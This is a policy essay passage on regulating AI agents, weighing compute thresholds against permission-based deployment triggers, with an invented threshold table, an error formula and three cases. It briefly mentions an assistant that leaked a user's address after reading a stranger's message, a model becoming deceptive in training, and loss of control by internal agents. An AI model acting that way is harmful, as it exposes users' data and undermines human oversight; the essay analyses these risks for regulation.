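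Regulation has gone furthest in payments. In August 2026 China's state-backed payment association issued the country's first industry guidelines for payments by AI agents, which include a "know your agent" mechanism, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). One reason for such a mechanism is that a bank may not know whether the user or an agent is paying. When ByteDance's phone assistant appeared, banks could not distinguish its actions from the user's, Lawfare reports.

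In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a rule on combinations of permissions, which Nannini and colleagues call the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action affecting people. The assistant that leaked Anna's address did all three, since it read a stranger's message, had access to the address book and could send what it found. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak.

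### An illustrative trigger

None of these documents provides a numerical test for a phone assistant. I invented the trigger below as an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It depends on the most serious action the product can take, whether a person confirms each step, and how many people use it each month.

| What the product may do | A person confirms each step | No confirmation |
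|---|---|---|
| Only read | No duty | No duty |
| Make reversible changes | No duty | Basic duty from 1 million users |
| Take irreversible steps | Basic duty; full duty from 100,000 users | Basic duty; full duty from 10,000 users |

Irreversible steps include payments, messages and permanent deletion. Sending private information off the phone also counts, even if the developer calls the function "search", because nobody can get the information back. The basic duty is to test the finished product on its own list of functions, keep the results for the authority and store a log on the phone. The full duty adds limits on amounts and recipients, a button for reporting mistakes, and a report to the authority when a serious error recurs.

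The number of users has some support as a measure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat it as a possible basis for a threshold alongside compute, and say that the choice should follow from the policy's goal. Here the goal is to limit irreversible mistakes, whose number per day is roughly:

N × a × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of users, a is the number of irreversible actions each user requests per day, e is the share that the assistant gets wrong, and c is the share of those errors that users catch before they take effect. Suppose each user requests one such action a day and the assistant gets 1 percent wrong. Without confirmation, 10,000 users would suffer 100 mistakes a day. If users catch 90 percent of errors when asked to confirm, it would take 100,000 users to produce the same number, so the threshold in that column is ten times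 higher.

This allowance depends heavily on people reading the screen. If they catch only half the errors, 100,000 users would suffer 500 mistakes a day, and the threshold for the full duty should fall to 20,000 users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, describes how asking the user every time is a burden, but leaving enforcement to a language model makes it hard to see why the model allowed something.

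An assistant with ten functions can avoid much of this, because ordinary code can enforce a fixed rule for each function. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes ones. Under that approach, a phone assistant would ask the user before making a payment but not before turning on the flashlight.

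### Three cases

The first two products below use the same 270-million-parameter model. The third is a language model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that its developer uses only for research. The compute trigger uses the existing EU and American thresholds, with no exemptions.

| Case | Compute trigger | Deployment trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar and flashlight helper, 2 million users, no confirmation | No duty | Basic duty |
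| Assistant that pays and sends messages, 50,000 users, no confirmation | No duty | Full duty |
| Very large research model, no outside users | Highest level of duties | No duty |

The compute trigger gives a sensible result for the helper, but partly by luck. If the helper's maker had chosen a model like the European Commission's Model C, the model would have crossed the EU's lower threshold, even though the flashlight would have been just as harmless.

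The deployment trigger imposes a duty on the helper only because it is popular, which is hard to justify for turning on a flashlight, though the duty takes little effort to meet. Calendar changes can still cause harm, because a wrong entry can be reversed only if someone notices it in time. A patient may discover that a hospital appointment was entered on the wrong day only after missing it. Letting the helper invite guests to an event would create another false alarm. An invitation is a message, so the product would move into the irreversible class even though most unwanted invitations are merely embarrassing.

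The compute trigger misses everything that makes the payment assistant risky. The deployment trigger applies the full duty, whose limits on amounts and recipients could have stopped the £50 payment to the wrong Sam. But it would also apply the full duty to an assistant that can only buy bus tickets for up to €3. A minimum payment size would correct that. The deployment trigger also ignores how good the model is, so a company with excellent test results would have the same duties as a careless competitor, unless the authority could relax them.

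A more serious gap concerns products that do harm without taking any action. The software that ranks job applicants only reads CVs and displays a score, so the illustrative trigger would class it as read-only, even though the score could keep someone from getting a job. The Apple feature that produced false news summaries would be in the same class. A trigger based on permissions could therefore only supplement the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, not replace it, by covering products that are dangerous because of what they do on the user's behalf.

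The results are reversed for the research model, which faces the heaviest duties under the compute trigger and none under the deployment trigger. Frazier and Reddie would regard those duties as excessive if the model really is confined to a laboratory. The AI Act might exempt such a model, since it excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

An AI system used only for research may still be unsafe, though, because research can involve a great deal of action. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends tracking what AI agents inside the leading companies may do without human approval, such as running experiments, deploying further agents and deciding how to use computing power. It links wider permissions to more likely and more severe loss of control. The illustrative trigger would miss these permissions because it applies to products and is based on their number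 of users. A rule could also cover internal permissions, but it would then have to drop the user thresholds, because one badly supervised agent with access to a company's research could matter more than a flashlight app with a million users.

### Objections to use-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on use come too late to address some of the most worrying risks. A model may become deceptive during training, long before anyone builds a product with it. Later users would have little chance of detecting this and might be deceived themselves. The objection is convincing for frontier models and is a good reason to keep rules for their developers. It is much weaker for the example assistant, whose model struggles to choose between functions.

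A deployment rule can apply before any accident happens, because the software company knows what its product can do when it writes the list of functions and can work out its duties before the first download. Model-level rules can also take actions into account. Nannini and colleagues report that, according to the EU's AI Office, a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate it as posing systemic risk.

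Another objection is that use-based rules multiply duties for small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on access to jobs, banking and other services. Because the bill also counted the small choices leading up to a final decision, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses that only used AI, but not those that developed it.

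This objection is strong against broad wording but weaker against a short list of actions. A developer can easily tell whether its app sends payments, but may need a lawyer to decide whether the app has a material impact on someone's opportunities. The duties also need to be proportionate. LawAI suggests exemptions or lighter requirements for groups such as small businesses and providers of cheap, high-volume services. Lighter requirements make sense here, but a complete exemption would not, because a small company's phone assistant is the kind of product these rules are meant to cover and can send a payment to the wrong person as easily as a large company's.

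Small companies can reasonably complain about the combined burden of regulation. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act and eight other EU laws that an agent's provider may have to consider. A new duty to test an assistant would be easier to accept if the same test record counted as evidence under product security and product liability law. That might save a small company more than an exemption from one of these laws would.

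The third objection is that makers can describe their products narrowly to avoid duties. Even honest companies find it hard to classify products by purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40 percent in the AI Act's risk categories. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses, in both their contracts and their software, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee.

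A rule based on permissions depends less on the company's description, because an authority can install the app and see what it can do. Companies could still try to disguise what their apps can do. Stein distinguishes tools with one purpose, such as sending cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as controlling a mouse. An assistant whose only function is "tap the screen" can make payments, write to people and delete files, so a rule would have to class such general tools as irreversible. A company might also call a payment reversible because the user has five seconds to cancel it, so the law would need to set a minimum cancellation period.

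A maker could also avoid regulation by dividing the work between two apps, so that one chooses the recipient and the amount and the other sends the money. The authority should treat the two as one product unless the second app asks the user to confirm, in which case the division does no harm. The maker should also have to check its product's classification again whenever an update adds a function or removes a confirmation.

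### Separate jobs and a shared budget

Few of these authors want only one kind of rule. Frazier and Reddie would keep compute as a reason to look more closely at training data and intended uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that some regulation of uses may be justified, and LawAI recommends different definitions for different policies. They disagree mainly about which approach should come first for the most advanced models, and settling that would not determine how to regulate a phone assistant.

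Rules for models and rules for products can also make up for each other's weaknesses. When a shared model is at fault, as in the earlier recruitment example, correcting it once would be more efficient than acting against each product, provided the companies that use it then installed the new version. A product rule would work better for a missing confirmation screen, because retraining the model would make mistakes rarer but still give the user no chance to stop one.

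The two approaches compete for staff and attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments have little technical expertise and should concentrate it on the frontier. That is a good reason not to have the same specialists inspect every app. But a consumer protection inspector with a phone could check whether an assistant asks before it sends money, without taking anyone away from frontier research.
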